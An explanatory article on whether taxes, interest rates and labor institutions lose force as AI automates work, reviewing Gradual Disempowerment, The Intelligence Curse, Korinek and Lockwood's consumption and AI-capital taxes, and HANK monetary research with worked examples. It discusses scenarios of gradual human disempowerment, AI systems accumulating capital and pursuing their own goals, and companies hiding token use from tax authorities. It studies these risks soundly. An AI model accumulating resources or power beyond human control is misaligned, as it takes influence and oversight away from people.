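# Do taxes, interest rates and labor-market institutions lose their grip when production needs fewer workers?

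## How governments steer an economy through wages and jobs

Governments and central banks influence the economy largely through people's pay. Income and payroll taxes fall on wages, central banks set interest rates partly to support employment, and most labor-law protections depend on an employment contract. Each of these is a lever, a policy instrument that a government, central bank or labor institution uses to change economic outcomes. Automation moves tasks from human workers to machines or software, including AI. Do the levers still work if automation leaves production needing many fewer workers?

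There are three broad answers. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) warn that people could gradually lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces their participation. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) think governments can shift taxation to other bases, first consumption and, much later, the capital of AI systems themselves. The Washington technology-policy think tank ITIF (2026) sees little reason to expect AI to differ from earlier technologies, to which workers adapted, and advises against redesigning the tax system around a collapse of labor income.

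### From wages to spending and taxes

Karabarbounis (2023), in *Perspectives on the Labor Share*, uses a toy economy that produces 100 dollars of output. Firms pay 60 dollars to workers and keep 40 as profit. They pay 20 dollars of the profit to shareholders as dividends and spend the other 20 on capital goods, such as machines, for future production. Households spend their 80 dollars of wages and dividends on goods and services, so firms receive the whole 100 dollars back as sales. The labor share, the part of national income that workers receive as wages and benefits, is 60 percent, and the capital share is the remaining 40 percent.

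If 60 cents of a dollar goes to wages and the government taxes wages at 30 percent, the treasury gets 18 cents and workers take home 42 (a calculation made for this reference). Workers spend most of the 42 cents, perhaps paying sales tax, and the shops' takings finance further production and wages. The government also puts its 18 cents back into the economy through teachers' salaries, pensions or unemployment benefits.

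How much money comes back as spending, and how soon, depends on who holds it. Economists measure this with the marginal propensity to consume, the part of an extra dollar of income that a household spends. In *Monetary Policy According to HANK*, Kaplan, Moll and Violante (2018) review studies of the checks that the US government sent out in 2001 and 2008 and report that households spent roughly 15 to 25 percent of the money on nondurable goods within the quarter. That average includes households with almost no cash in reserve, which spend a large part of any windfall, and households with ample savings, which spend very little. As Kulveit and colleagues put it, consumers have money to spend mainly because they can do useful work, and US consumer spending is around 70 percent of GDP.

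The labor share is harder to measure than the toy economy suggests. International Business Times (2026), in *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy*, put employee compensation at 49.6 percent of gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026. The title of a Bureau of Labor Statistics release, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*, gives a higher figure. Both are historic lows, but the first counts only employees. The official measure, Karabarbounis explains, leaves out government and owner-occupied housing and credits the self-employed with the hourly wage of employees. Their pay has to be estimated because no tax form separates, for example, an Uber driver's pay for driving from the return on the car.

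Taxes take money out of this loop when firms pay wages and when households spend them, and transfers put money back in. About three quarters of US federal tax revenue comes from labor, according to *The future of tax policy* (Korinek and Lockwood, 2026). When a firm lays people off, their tax bills fall and their unemployment benefits start, which supports their spending. Taxes and benefits that cushion a downturn in this way, without a new policy decision, are called automatic stabilizers, and they depend on workers being on a payroll.

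Labor-market rules work one step earlier, when a firm pays workers out of its revenue. A minimum wage sets the lowest hourly rate a firm can pay, collective bargaining changes how revenue is divided between wages and profits, and a hiring subsidy lowers what a worker costs the employer. The central bank's interest rate affects the spending step, for both households and firms.

### What a cut in interest rates does

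A transmission channel is the chain of causes by which a policy change reaches spending, jobs and prices. For interest rates, the chain depends on sticky wages and prices, which adjust slowly. Employers typically review pay once a year or so, and many firms keep their prices unchanged for months. If every wage and price adjusted at once, a central bank could change the price level and very little else. Because they lag, a lower policy rate also lowers the interest rate after inflation, and firms meet the resulting demand by producing more. In *Macroeconomic Policies for AI* (Fornaro and Wolf, 2026), the same lag lets the central bank influence employment.

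A rate cut has some direct effects that don't depend on a change in wages. Mortgages and car loans get cheaper and saving pays less, so some households buy now what they would have bought later. More investment projects earn enough to cover firms' borrowing costs, and share and house prices rise. The indirect effects follow when firms need more staff to meet the new demand. They hire and pay more, and workers spend the extra income, including those who never borrowed at the new rate.

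In the older standard models, a single representative household stands in for everybody, and nearly all of the effect of a rate change comes through the direct route. Kaplan and colleagues replaced that household with a large population whose savings resemble those in US survey data. (HANK, in their title, stands for Heterogeneous Agent New Keynesian, a model with many different households and sticky prices.) About three in ten of these households have no liquid savings, though two thirds of that group own something less liquid, such as a house. Households without liquid savings cannot easily move spending between now and later when the rate changes, but their spending responds strongly to a bigger paycheck. Wealthier savers lose interest income when rates fall, which offsets part of their incentive to spend.

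The experiment was a surprise interest-rate cut of one percentage point, annualized, that faded over the following quarters. Over the first year, the direct effect accounted for 19 percent of the rise in household consumption, higher wages for 51 percent, and government transfers for 32 percent. Transfers rose because, in the baseline, the government balances its budget by passing its interest savings to households. Changes in share prices and returns on illiquid assets offset 2 percent of the rise. These count as indirect effects in the paper, so "direct" is narrower here than in the everyday sense above. The share from wages ranged from 38 to 56 percent across the main variants. Total consumption responded almost 50 percent more than in the single-household models, so dependence on wages did not weaken the rate cut. It did make the effect harder to fine-tune, because the central bank must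 rely on what happens in labor markets and the government's budget.

Kaplan and colleagues set the labor share in their model at 60 percent, so the 51 percent describes an economy that still pays people in roughly the familiar way. It does not show that a rate cut would lose half its force in an economy with hardly any wages. Share prices can also take over some of the role of wages. In a follow-up, *A Further Look at the Propagation of Monetary Policy Shocks in HANK*, Alves, Kaplan and colleagues (2020) made it costly for firms to change their capital stock quickly. The total response of consumption stayed the same, but more of the indirect effect came through share prices and less through labor income. This is somewhat reassuring for a central bank, but less so for households that own no shares, because they don't gain directly when share prices rise.

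### Production as a set of tasks

To analyze how automation affects a government's ability to steer the economy, economists need a model of production in which machines can take over work task by task. Most recent papers use one from Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, in which producing the economy's output requires many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a fraction J, which rises as AI improves. For each task that either can do, a firm picks whichever is cheaper.

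In the simplest version, which Fornaro and Wolf use, firms spend the same amount on every task, and a machine is always the cheaper choice where it is able to do the job. The division of income follows at once. If machines do 40 percent of the tasks, 40 percent of spending goes to the owners of machines and 60 percent to workers. J is the capital share, and 1 − J is the labor share. Writing Y for output, L for the amount of labor and w for the wage:

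w × L = (1 − J) × Y

The equation does not require unemployment. Bastani, Graetz and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Automation, and Fiscal Pressure*, use the same setup and hold the workforce fixed, so a rise in automation moves tasks to machines while everyone stays employed on the tasks that remain. They also treat the change in J as net of any new tasks that people take up. The labor share can therefore fall a long way under full employment, so a low unemployment rate does not prove that automation has changed nothing.

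What happens to the wage is less obvious, because a rise in J pushes on it from two sides. Workers get a smaller slice, but output per worker goes up. In the main version of the model by Bastani and colleagues, firms can rent as many machines as they like at a going world price, and the wage rises. The reason is competition. Call the cost of doing one task by machine c. Competition keeps the cost of a unit of output equal to its price, which the model sets at 1:

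c^J × w^(1 − J) = 1

With c fixed below 1, a larger J makes the first term smaller, so w must rise to keep the product at 1. Machines are plentiful and workers are scarce, so the savings go to workers as higher wages. If the stock of machines is held fixed instead, wages fall in the benchmark scenario. Whether wages rise or fall therefore depends on how elastic the supply of machines is, which the model alone does not determine.

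The assumption of equal spending on every task is also questionable. If tasks are poor substitutes for each other, making one of them very cheap shrinks its share of total spending, and the tasks that still need people take a larger share. The labor share then falls by less than J rises, and might not fall at all. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) bases its account of growth on such bottlenecks, called weak links. Setting J equal to the capital share is therefore a simplification that is useful for tracing how a lever responds to automation, but a poor basis for forecasting the labor share in 2040.

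### A smaller share of a larger economy

Total pay can rise even as the labor share falls, because it equals the labor share times output, and output may grow faster than the share shrinks. Suppose the labor share drops from 60 to 10 percent, an enormous change by historical standards. If output grows sixfold over the same period, total pay stays the same. The table, calculated for this reference, follows the 100-dollar economy through that case and adds the 30 percent wage tax.

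| | Starting point | Share falls, output unchanged | Share falls, output grows sixfold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output (dollars) | 100 | 100 | 600 |
| Labor share | 60% | 10% | 10% |
| Total pay (dollars) | 60 | 10 | 60 |
| Wage-tax receipts (dollars) | 18 | 3 | 18 |
| Receipts as a share of output | 18% | 3% | 3% |

How comforting the last column is depends greatly on timing. Output takes about 90 years to grow sixfold at 2 percent growth a year, and about 19 years at 10 percent (also calculated for this reference). If the labor share falls faster than output grows, pay drops, and people have to get by on less until output catches up.

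Some of the disagreement over revenue comes from mixing two measures: the dollars collected and revenue relative to the size of the economy. ITIF, in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026), uses the first. It calculates that a labor share of about 57 percent would have to fall by 5 percentage points in a single year before tax revenue declined, a drop with no historical precedent. Bastani and colleagues use the second. They find that tax receipts rise with automation but by less than the economy grows, and they count the gap as fiscal pressure. Both findings can be right, and whether a government is in trouble depends on which of its expenses grow with the economy and which stay fixed.

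### What it means for a lever to weaken

People who worry that policy will "lose its grip" mean at least three different things by it, and evidence for one often doesn't support the others.

The base that a policy acts on may shrink relative to the economy. In the table's wage tax example, receipts fall from 18 percent of output to 3 percent, even though the rate stays the same and every worker still pays. Raising the rate helps only up to a point. At a labor share of 10 percent, even a 100 percent wage tax would collect 10 percent of output, assuming everyone kept working.

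A given policy change may also have less effect, whatever the size of the base it applies to. A minimum wage could cover as many workers as before but protect fewer of them, because employers can respond to an increase by replacing workers with machines. It is unclear whether interest rate changes would have more or less effect. *Implications of Artificial Intelligence for Monetary Policy*, by Hartmann and Maver (2025) of the European Central Bank, describes effects in both directions. If the threat of automation weakens workers' bargaining power, wages react less to unemployment, and a rate change moves inflation less. Pricing algorithms that respond to shocks almost at once would strengthen the effect on inflation. Consumption could respond more or less strongly, depending on whether AI adds more to the number of poorer households, who react strongly to monetary policy, or to the incomes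 of richer ones, who barely react. Hartmann and Maver decline to call any of this a prediction, which seems right.

The third worry is that governments may have less reason to use their economic tools for the public, even if those tools still work and have an ample base. A state that depends on taxing wages has a stake in its citizens being employed, healthy and reasonably content. Kulveit and colleagues argue that a state funded mainly by taxes on AI profits would have little incentive to ensure that its citizens have a say. This makes the three answers harder to combine, because taxing AI capital, which Korinek and Lockwood propose for the far end of the transition, would repair the shrinking tax base but also create the kind of state that Kulveit and colleagues fear.

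## The view that people lose influence when their labor is no longer needed

Kulveit and colleagues worry about a gradual loss of control, whereas most warnings about losing control of AI involve a sudden event, such as a coup or an AI system that seizes power. In their scenario, companies and governments hand over one task after another because AI does it better or more cheaply. Each decision looks sensible at the time, but people end up with very little influence over the economy or the state. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and one of the paper's six authors, told the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours (2026) that this could happen even with aligned AI, meaning systems that reliably pursue the goals of the people or groups who operate them.

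### Why institutions serve people now

Kulveit and colleagues give two reasons why economies and governments broadly produce what people want. One is that people exert explicit control by voting, striking and choosing what to buy. The other is that institutions need human work. A government that lets its workers fall sick collects less tax, and a general who wants to fire on a crowd needs soldiers who will do it. This dependence protects people even when they do nothing to assert themselves, but it is easy to overlook because no society has ever been without it.

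If machines do the work, the dependence on workers disappears, and people's explicit control weakens too. A strike has no force if the employer can do without the strikers. Consumers have less say over what firms produce once their spending is a small part of the total. Votes still count, but the winner may be unable to keep their promises. In Rob Wiblin's highlights of the interview, Duvenaud expects every politician to promise something about jobs but none to have a workable way of slowing automation, because competition limits what anyone in office can do.

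This view assumes that Western states have treated their citizens well for the last two or three centuries because free, educated people made those states richer and stronger. As Duvenaud puts it, "Life can only get so bad when you're needed." That is a strong reading of history. Drago and Laine (2025) share the worry in *The Intelligence Curse*, but they list three causes: Enlightenment ideas, growing wealth, and the incentives of states. AI would add to the wealth, and its effect on the ideas is hard to predict, so only the incentives would clearly get worse. The view therefore depends on incentives having been a major cause, and Drago and Laine do not try to estimate how much they contributed.

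Kulveit and colleagues add that institutions already reward some outcomes that are bad for people, and that AI would pursue those rewards more efficiently. Duvenaud's example is clickbait. Viewers regret the hours they spend on it and producers know they are making clickbait, but a producer who switches to something better loses the audience. Giving every viewer and producer a loyal AI assistant does not change that incentive.

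The last step is feedback between institutions. Companies can use economic power to influence laws, those laws can bring them more economic power, and culture affects what voters and consumers will accept from both. Tom Davidson, who studies how small groups might use AI to seize power, is unconvinced by this step in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if people keep most of the money, they also keep control of demand for culture, so AI-made culture that harms its audience should lose out. In a later essay, *Post-AGI Economics As If Nothing Ever Happens* (2026), Kulveit disputes the assumption that people's preferences would stay their own. He compares people dealing with much more capable AI to a five-year-old dealing with parents. The child has real preferences, but the parents can usually change them, often just by pointing out consequences. If he is right, spending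 power protects people less than Davidson thinks.

### Why firms would stop relying on people

Kulveit and colleagues describe four economic mechanisms. The most familiar is competition. A firm that keeps people in jobs that AI does better loses business to firms that don't, whatever its managers would prefer. Companies can also add software faster than skilled workers, who take years to train, because they can start another copy of a program as soon as they have the computing power. Taxes and regulations favor software too, since employers pay payroll taxes and must respect limits on working time, while few comparable duties apply to software. Finally, if students, firms and governments expect machines to take over an occupation, they invest less in training people for it, which leaves people less able to compete.

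Governments partly control two of these mechanisms. A payroll tax funds the state but also gives firms a reason to automate, so a government could slow the process a little by taxing labor less. It could also subsidize training. Neither measure would do much about copying, which is the biggest difference between AI and earlier machines.

The standard economic objection to the idea that people could become unemployable is comparative advantage. Even if machines are better at everything, their time is worth most in the tasks where their lead is largest, so it makes sense to leave some other tasks to people. Duvenaud accepts this in principle but doubts that the gain would outweigh the trouble of employing people. He points out that nobody wants to hire twelve-year-olds even at a dollar an hour, though he notes that this is also illegal. Kulveit gives a better answer in a later essay. Comparative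 advantage depends on the machine having to give up one task to do another. If the owner can start a second copy, giving the task to a machine costs only as much as that copy. The theorem remains true, but the wage it guarantees could be thousands of times lower than today's minimum wage.

Restrepo (2025), a Yale economist, derives a similar result in a chapter for a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. He assumes that computers can do all economically valuable work and that computing power keeps growing. The economy then automates every task that would otherwise hold back growth, though people may keep some work that is not essential to growth. Wages converge to the value of the computing resources needed to replace the worker, and labor's share of income converges to zero. As in the simpler task model, this could happen even if everyone had a job. The model formally supports the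 economic premise of the disempowerment argument, under strong assumptions.

### Rich without influence, or short of necessities

The outcome for people could then take two forms. In one, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment, people are well off, perhaps much richer than now, but have little effect on what the economy produces or where it is heading. If output in the earlier 100-dollar example grew twelvefold instead of sixfold while the labor share fell to 10 percent, total pay would double, but 90 percent of all income would go to capital (a calculation made for this reference). Most firms would then have more profitable customers than wage earners.

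In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to get necessities even though the economy is enormous. Duvenaud expects this only after a long and rather pleasant period in which nearly everything gets cheaper. The trouble starts when the machine economy has doubled so many times that some basic resource, such as land or energy, becomes scarce again and people have to bid against machines for it. If people's incomes grew by 2 percent a year and the price of land by 10 percent, after 20 years incomes would be about 49 percent higher and land would cost 6.7 times as much. The same household could then afford only 22 percent of the land it could before (also calculated for this reference, with invented growth rates), and might have nowhere to live even if it had excellent medicine.

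The most important reply to this view is that people own the machines. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) identifies a group of experts who expect near-complete automation but think that people will remain in the economy as holders of capital and as consumers. Davidson explains why. If AI systems earn no wages, all income is capital income and goes to human owners, who can have AI invest it for them. If AI systems do earn wages, competition between copies may push those wages down to running costs. If the wages stay high, governments can tax them at more than 50 percent and give people the money.

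AI systems might come to own capital themselves. *How to Count AIs* (2026), a law paper on liability for what AI agents do, discusses corporations run by AI, which it calls A-corps. It accepts that successful A-corps would accumulate resources and that AI might therefore end up controlling much of the economy. It responds that the returns from automation have to go somewhere, and that protection against some kinds of disempowerment will have to be political. That may be true, but it leaves the state to solve the problem.

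In a later essay, Kulveit makes a different objection to the ownership reply. A property right is often a row in a database that a state or company maintains, and it is worth something because the state is willing and able to enforce it. Economic models usually assume this enforcement. Duvenaud draws a parallel with the English aristocracy before the Industrial Revolution, which had the land and the political connections but still missed most of the new wealth. He also mentions kings, who once owned everything and became figureheads. But in England that took a civil war, an execution and the overthrow of another king, so it is a poor model for a quiet loss of control. The aristocrats are a better model, but they stayed comfortable for a long time, which looks like relative disempowerment at most. Duvenaud says he has no "slam-dunk story" for why people would fail to keep a small income from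 the machine economy forever.

Davidson's reply seems strong to me against the claim that all of humanity loses control. It does much less to settle whether economic policy tools would still work, because he expects only a small fraction of people to own significant capital. Everyone else would live on whatever the government decided to pay them.

### When the levers outlast the reason to use them

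People who worry about inequality usually assume that the state can correct it by taxing some people and supporting others. The disempowerment thesis adds that the falling need for labor also puts the state under pressure. Once wages stop supporting most households, the government has to support them, just as it stops depending on them for revenue, staff and soldiers.

The income tax, the central bank's duty to support employment, and parliament's power to tax capital and pay every citizen a dividend could all remain in place. But the government would lack a reason to use them for the public's benefit, and rewriting the tax code would not give it one.

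Duvenaud also thinks that politics would change if most people lived on a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Today one person can usually get richer without making a neighbor poorer. If everyone depended on the same public fund, people would get ahead by persuading the government to favor their group, and those without jobs would have plenty of time to do it. He suggests that a state in which 30 or 40 percent of the population could protest full-time would restrict protest to survive. Wiblin noticed a tension in the idea that citizens would lose their political freedom because they had become such effective activists, and Duvenaud agreed that this was what he meant. He also conceded that the contest need not be zero-sum, because citizens could campaign together for a larger payment. A government with a rapidly growing economy might well spend less by agreeing to that payment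 than by repressing protest.

Davidson accepts that states lose an incentive to look after citizens who do no valuable work, and that power could end up with a few owners, executives and officials. He does not see why those few would then lose power too. By his count, a few dozen people control the leading countries and AI companies. With aligned AI, they would have truthful and extremely capable advisers to warn them, and they are few enough to reach an agreement. Duvenaud is less confident about agreements, because many people saw the First World War coming and their attempts to prevent it contributed to the problem.

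For taxes and transfers, it makes little difference whether a handful of people or AI systems hold power, because ordinary citizens are no more able to get a capital tax spent on them in one case than in the other. Having good AI advisers of their own would help citizens, and Duvenaud calls this the biggest reason for hope. Such advisers could forecast the effects of a law, explain which vote protects a person's interests and help people organize. He worries that governments won't allow this. They already have good reasons to stop AI from helping with bombs, and he expects them to also limit its help with highly effective protests, so that officials get fully loyal systems and everyone else gets a restricted version.

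### "The Intelligence Curse"

Drago and Laine reach a similar conclusion with a simpler argument. They argue that states and companies look after ordinary people because people bring in taxes or profits, and because they can threaten the position of those in power by voting or revolting. AI removes the first reason. Companies begin by hiring fewer juniors, then cut jobs from the bottom up, and eventually need hardly any staff. Schools and hospitals then no longer pay for themselves. Parents may well prefer human teachers, but the state has no financial reason to fund the schools.

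The name "intelligence curse" comes from the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than comparable countries. Many of these countries are rentier states, whose governments get most of their income from resources or other outside sources and little from taxing their citizens. Drago and Laine expect AI to be worse than oil because oil runs out and needs workers to extract it, while AI keeps improving and could also replace the soldiers and officials a ruler depends on.

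Drago and Laine differ from Kulveit and colleagues mainly on who ends up with the power. They mostly describe a future in which the people who own capital when AI replaces labor keep their advantage permanently, because nobody can work their way up anymore, though they mention extinction as the worst case. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, the powerful can lose control too. The remedies differ accordingly. Drago and Laine want to strengthen democratic institutions and keep people economically useful by developing AI that makes workers more productive and spreading control of it widely. They have less faith in a basic income, partly because a country that taxes its AI companies to pay for one could fall behind its competitors.

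Drago and Laine also offer a warning sign that anyone can check. They write that the curse is taking hold when government budgets elsewhere start to look more like those of Norway, where oil supplies about 30 percent of state revenue, and Saudi Arabia, where it supplies 75 percent. In 2022, corporate taxes supplied an average of 11.5 percent of revenue in OECD countries, a group of mostly rich economies. But Norway has one of the highest living standards in the world, so a budget can depend on a resource without the population suffering for it. The sign would therefore show that the incentive had changed, but not that anyone had acted on it.

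Drago and Laine attribute Norway's success to the strong democracy and capable civil service it had before it found oil. On the forum LessWrong, a reader of *The Intelligence Curse* objected that Norway and Congo differ in too many ways for the comparison to prove that good institutions explain their different outcomes. The reader also found it implausible that AI would become able to do every job and then remain stably under the control of a handful of owners.

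The argument also has a more basic gap. Rich democracies spend heavily on pensions even though retired people contribute little to the treasury, because pensioners vote and workers expect to become pensioners. The lack of a return on investment does not by itself stop a government from paying. Drago and Laine could correctly answer that today's pensions depend on taxes from people who work. But their first reason leads to mass poverty only if the second, the vote, also fails, and they offer less support for that step than Kulveit and colleagues do.

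### How much confidence the argument deserves

*Gradual Disempowerment* argues from mechanisms and history and has no quantitative model. It does not estimate the labor share below which votes begin to lose influence, or how fast this would happen. *Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) tries to fill this gap by writing the thesis as linked equations and simulating them. The simulation can show whether the feedback is possible, but the strength of the feedback has to be assumed because there is no economy without human labor to measure.

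Kulveit and colleagues describe the US labor share as stable at about 60 percent for over a century, but the official measure has fallen to a record low of 52.8 percent. The error doesn't refute their argument, which is about what happens when the share approaches zero, but it does remove the contrast between a stable past and an AI-driven break. The decline also suggests that the share can fall by several points without obviously changing what an election can achieve.

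Without a model, estimates of the danger vary widely. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, calls gradual disempowerment the baseline scenario even if developers solve alignment to users, provided nothing more dramatic happens first. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) treats a related scenario, in which AI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions, as a tail risk. Davidson guesses that disempowerment of all humans despite solved alignment is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI. These are personal judgments, and the evidence so far doesn't rule out any of them.

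They also lead to different advice about timing. Davidson would leave most of the work for later, because a slow process gives people time to understand it and better AI to help them respond. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) proposes that governments tax the use of AI now, while they still have an incentive to do so for their citizens' benefit. It overstates the resource curse by claiming that most people in Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. Its case for acting early is more reasonable, since new taxes are easier to pass while most voters still have jobs and bargaining power. But a later government that no longer needed its citizens could keep the tax and spend the revenue on something else.

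## The view that taxes and transfers can be rebuilt without wages

Korinek and Lockwood ask what a government could tax once wages are only a small part of national income. They set aside whether it would still want to spend money on its citizens. They propose taxing consumption in the first stage of automation, then shifting to taxes on AI capital in the second. They assume transformative AI, meaning machines that can do essentially all economically valuable work. They accept that people may still want some things made by people, but they study the harsher case because it would require the most rethinking of today's tax advice.

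### Two stages

In the first stage, machines do most of the work, but people own the machines and buy most of what the economy produces. The government can then raise little by taxing wages, but it can still raise a lot by taxing household spending. Sales taxes and value-added taxes become the main source of revenue, and the government returns part of the money as an equal payment to everyone. That payment makes even a flat tax progressive, because it adds proportionally more to a small income than to a large one.

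In the second stage, AI systems also use up a growing share of output, for example to build more data centers and power plants. AI systems might run companies on their own and reinvest nearly everything, or a few people might own the industry, already buy all they want, and reinvest the rest. Either way, households consume little of the output, so a consumption tax misses most of it. The government then has to tax capital directly, including the part of its return that should go untaxed under standard tax theory.

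The limits on taxation change too. Today, economists worry mainly that high taxes discourage work. If work adds little to output, other problems matter more, such as evasion and a shift to activities that the government can't tax. A consumption tax makes a dishwasher more expensive, for example, but not washing dishes by hand. Doubling a tax rate tends to roughly quadruple the loss from such distortions. Korinek and Lockwood would therefore tax some goods more than others, which most economists advise against today. In *Discussion of Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood*, Weinzierl (2025) of Harvard Business School isn't convinced that such refinements would be worth the trouble.

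### How a tax on spending reaches wages and wealth

Apart from transfers, a household can only spend what it earns and what it already owns, so a tax on all spending also falls on wages and wealth. Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax is equivalent to a tax on wages plus a one-time tax on the wealth people hold at the start, both at the rate

τC / (1 + τC)

Here τC is the consumption tax as a share of the price before tax. The government also has to adjust its transfers and savings to match.

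Suppose τC is 25 percent, so the equivalent tax rate on wages and initial savings is 0.25 / 1.25, or 20 percent. A household has 100,000 dollars in savings and will earn 900,000 dollars in wages over its lifetime, ignoring interest. Under the consumption tax, it can buy goods worth 800,000 dollars before tax and pays the other 200,000 in tax. Under the 20 percent tax, it keeps 720,000 dollars of its wages and 80,000 of its savings, which buy the same 800,000 dollars of goods (calculated for this reference).

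A constant consumption tax also leaves the reward for saving unchanged, because the household pays the same rate whether it spends now or in 30 years. A tax on investment income reduces that reward, and the loss grows the longer people wait to spend. If savings earn 5 percent a year and the government takes 30 percent of that return, a dollar saved today buys about 1.4 percent less after one year than it would without the tax, and 35 percent less after 30 years (also calculated for this reference).

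In Korinek and Lockwood's model, a government can replace any tax on ordinary investment income with a higher consumption tax and leave no household worse off. The proof makes the strong assumptions that nobody has trouble borrowing and that people's relative earning power never changes. Households without liquid savings would gain little from a higher return on saving but would pay more for what they buy.

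Korinek and Lockwood calculate the consumption tax that could replace all current US taxes. Tax revenue is around 25 percent of GDP and consumption is about two thirds of income, so the rate would be 0.25 / (2/3), or about 37.5 percent. By the formula above, that equals a tax of about 27 percent on wages and initial wealth. Adding a basic income worth 20 percent of GDP would raise the consumption tax rate to 67.5 percent, assuming consumption stayed at two thirds of income. The 27 and 67.5 percent figures were calculated for this reference.

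### Why rents are a better target than normal returns

The normal return is what an investor must earn to invest at all, after allowing for risk. Rent is whatever the investor earns above it. Suppose an investor needs 5 percent and a project pays 12 percent, so the rent is 7 percent. If the government takes 80 percent of the rent, the investor still earns 6.4 percent and goes ahead, so the tax raises money without changing the decision. If it instead takes 60 percent of the whole return, the investor is left with 4.8 percent and drops the project, so the tax raises nothing (calculated for this reference).

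A government can tax only returns above the normal return without knowing what the normal return is. Under a cash-flow tax, firms deduct the full cost of an investment immediately but cannot deduct interest. At a rate of 50 percent, the government in effect pays half the cost and takes half the proceeds. If a project turns 100 dollars into 105, the investor puts in 50 dollars and gets back 52.50, and so still earns 5 percent (calculated for this reference). The government also earns 5 percent on its half, so it comes out ahead only if the project pays more than the normal return.

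For this to work, the government must also pay out when firms lose money, which is difficult in practice. It is also hard to tell rent from a reward for risk. If nine of ten equal investments in AI start-ups fail and the tenth pays back 10.5 times the money put into it, the winner looks highly profitable, but the average return across all ten is 5 percent and there is no rent (calculated for this reference). A windfall tax on the winner would make the whole group of investments unattractive.

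Land is the classic source of rent because nobody can produce more of it in response to a higher price. Korinek and Lockwood add radio spectrum, satellite orbits, some mineral deposits, datasets that nobody can copy, and the profits of monopolies. Rents might become a large tax base if a few companies dominate AI. Natural resources alone would not be enough, at least for now. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) cites an earlier figure of less than 5 percent for their share of income. Even a 100 percent tax on that income would therefore raise less than a fifth of current US revenue.

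### Taxing AI services when people consume them

Public debate has focused on more visible targets. Bill Gates wants to tax robots that replace workers, the economist Simon Johnson has called a compute tax a sensible way to slow automation, and President Trump wants AI firms to give something back to the public. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, lists these ideas and rejects their shared premise that the tax code undertaxes capital relative to labor. Korinek and Lockwood are more sympathetic but think several of the proposals would be premature.

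| Proposal | What the government would tax or share in | When Korinek and Lockwood would use it |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign wealth funds, windfall clauses, universal basic capital | Ownership or profits of AI companies | Starting before the first stage |
| Taxes on tokens, digital services and robot services | What consumers pay for AI services | First stage, with business use exempt |
| Taxes on land, spectrum and monopoly profits | Rents | Throughout |
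| Robot and compute taxes | Machines and computing hardware | Mainly second stage, earlier only if consumption taxes fall short |
| Tax on AI capital | The accumulated resources of autonomous AI systems | Second stage |

Tokens are the small pieces of text that a language model reads and writes, and developers often charge by the token. Korinek and Lockwood would tax them when a consumer uses a chatbot, but not when a factory or research lab uses the same model. They rely on a standard result in public finance that taxes on business inputs make firms produce less efficiently, so it is better to tax the finished product.

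Suppose a law firm can have a contract checked by AI for 100 dollars or by a paralegal for 105. A 10 percent tax on business tokens raises the AI's price to 110 dollars, so the firm chooses the paralegal. The work then costs 5 dollars more than necessary, and the tax raises no money (calculated for this reference). A tax on the client's bill would raise money however the firm did the work. The same reasoning leads Korinek and Lockwood to compare a compute tax with taxing steel during the industrial revolution. Korinek sits unpaid on an advisory council of Anthropic, a company that such a tax would hit, though he and Lockwood state that Anthropic had no input into their analysis.

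Korinek and Lockwood acknowledge that a tax on business use can be worthwhile if it steers companies toward technology that helps workers and if compensating people afterward is expensive. The government then accepts some waste to protect wages. According to work they cite by Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, this steering stops being effective once labor has lost most of its value.

Even a tax limited to consumers needs enforcement. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* describes how an AI company could underreport its tokens, since only the company sees the whole process, including reasoning hidden from users. The paper proposes that cloud providers keep independent counts. If the count fails, authorities would apply an estimated charge for each type of model, and as a last resort they would inspect the model's internal workings. The paper concedes that the first two methods are not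 ready, so authorities would have to begin with inspections. Companies that run open models on their own hardware could avoid the system altogether.

For ordinary consumers, a percentage tax on chatbot subscriptions is easier because nobody has to count tokens, and a government that already has a value-added tax can collect it the same way. Taxing the sale also gives revenue to the country where the customer lives, even if the data center is elsewhere. The main risk may be diplomatic, since the United States threatened tariffs against countries that imposed digital services taxes on its technology companies.

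### Harvesting the capital of AI systems

For the second stage, Korinek and Lockwood imagine a single AI system that owns all capital. Each year it uses part of the output for its own goals, and the government cannot tax that part. The government taxes the rest at a constant rate τK, and people live entirely on the revenue. Setting the rate is like deciding how much timber to cut from a growing forest. A higher rate gives people more now but slows the growth of capital, leaving less to tax later.

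People in the model value a dollar next year at β times a dollar today, where β is slightly below 1. Their satisfaction increases with the logarithm of consumption, so each doubling is worth the same to them. Leaving out terms that don't depend on the tax, the government maximizes

ln(τK) / (1 − β) + β × ln(1 − τK) / (1 − β)²

The first term is the benefit of taking a larger share every year, and the second is the cost of slower growth. The two balance at the margin when

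τK = 1 − β

If people discount the future by about 4 percent a year, β is 0.96 and the best tax rate is 4 percent.

The 4 percent tax falls on the capital stock together with what it has produced, after the AI system's own spending, and not just on profits. If capital worth 100 dollars grows to 120 in a year, the government takes 4.80 dollars, which is 24 percent of the gain (calculated for this reference). Today's corporate taxes provide some of the necessary institutions, but they would have to change. Companies can now deduct interest and the wear on their equipment, which roughly exempts the normal return, whereas a harvesting tax would deliberately include it.

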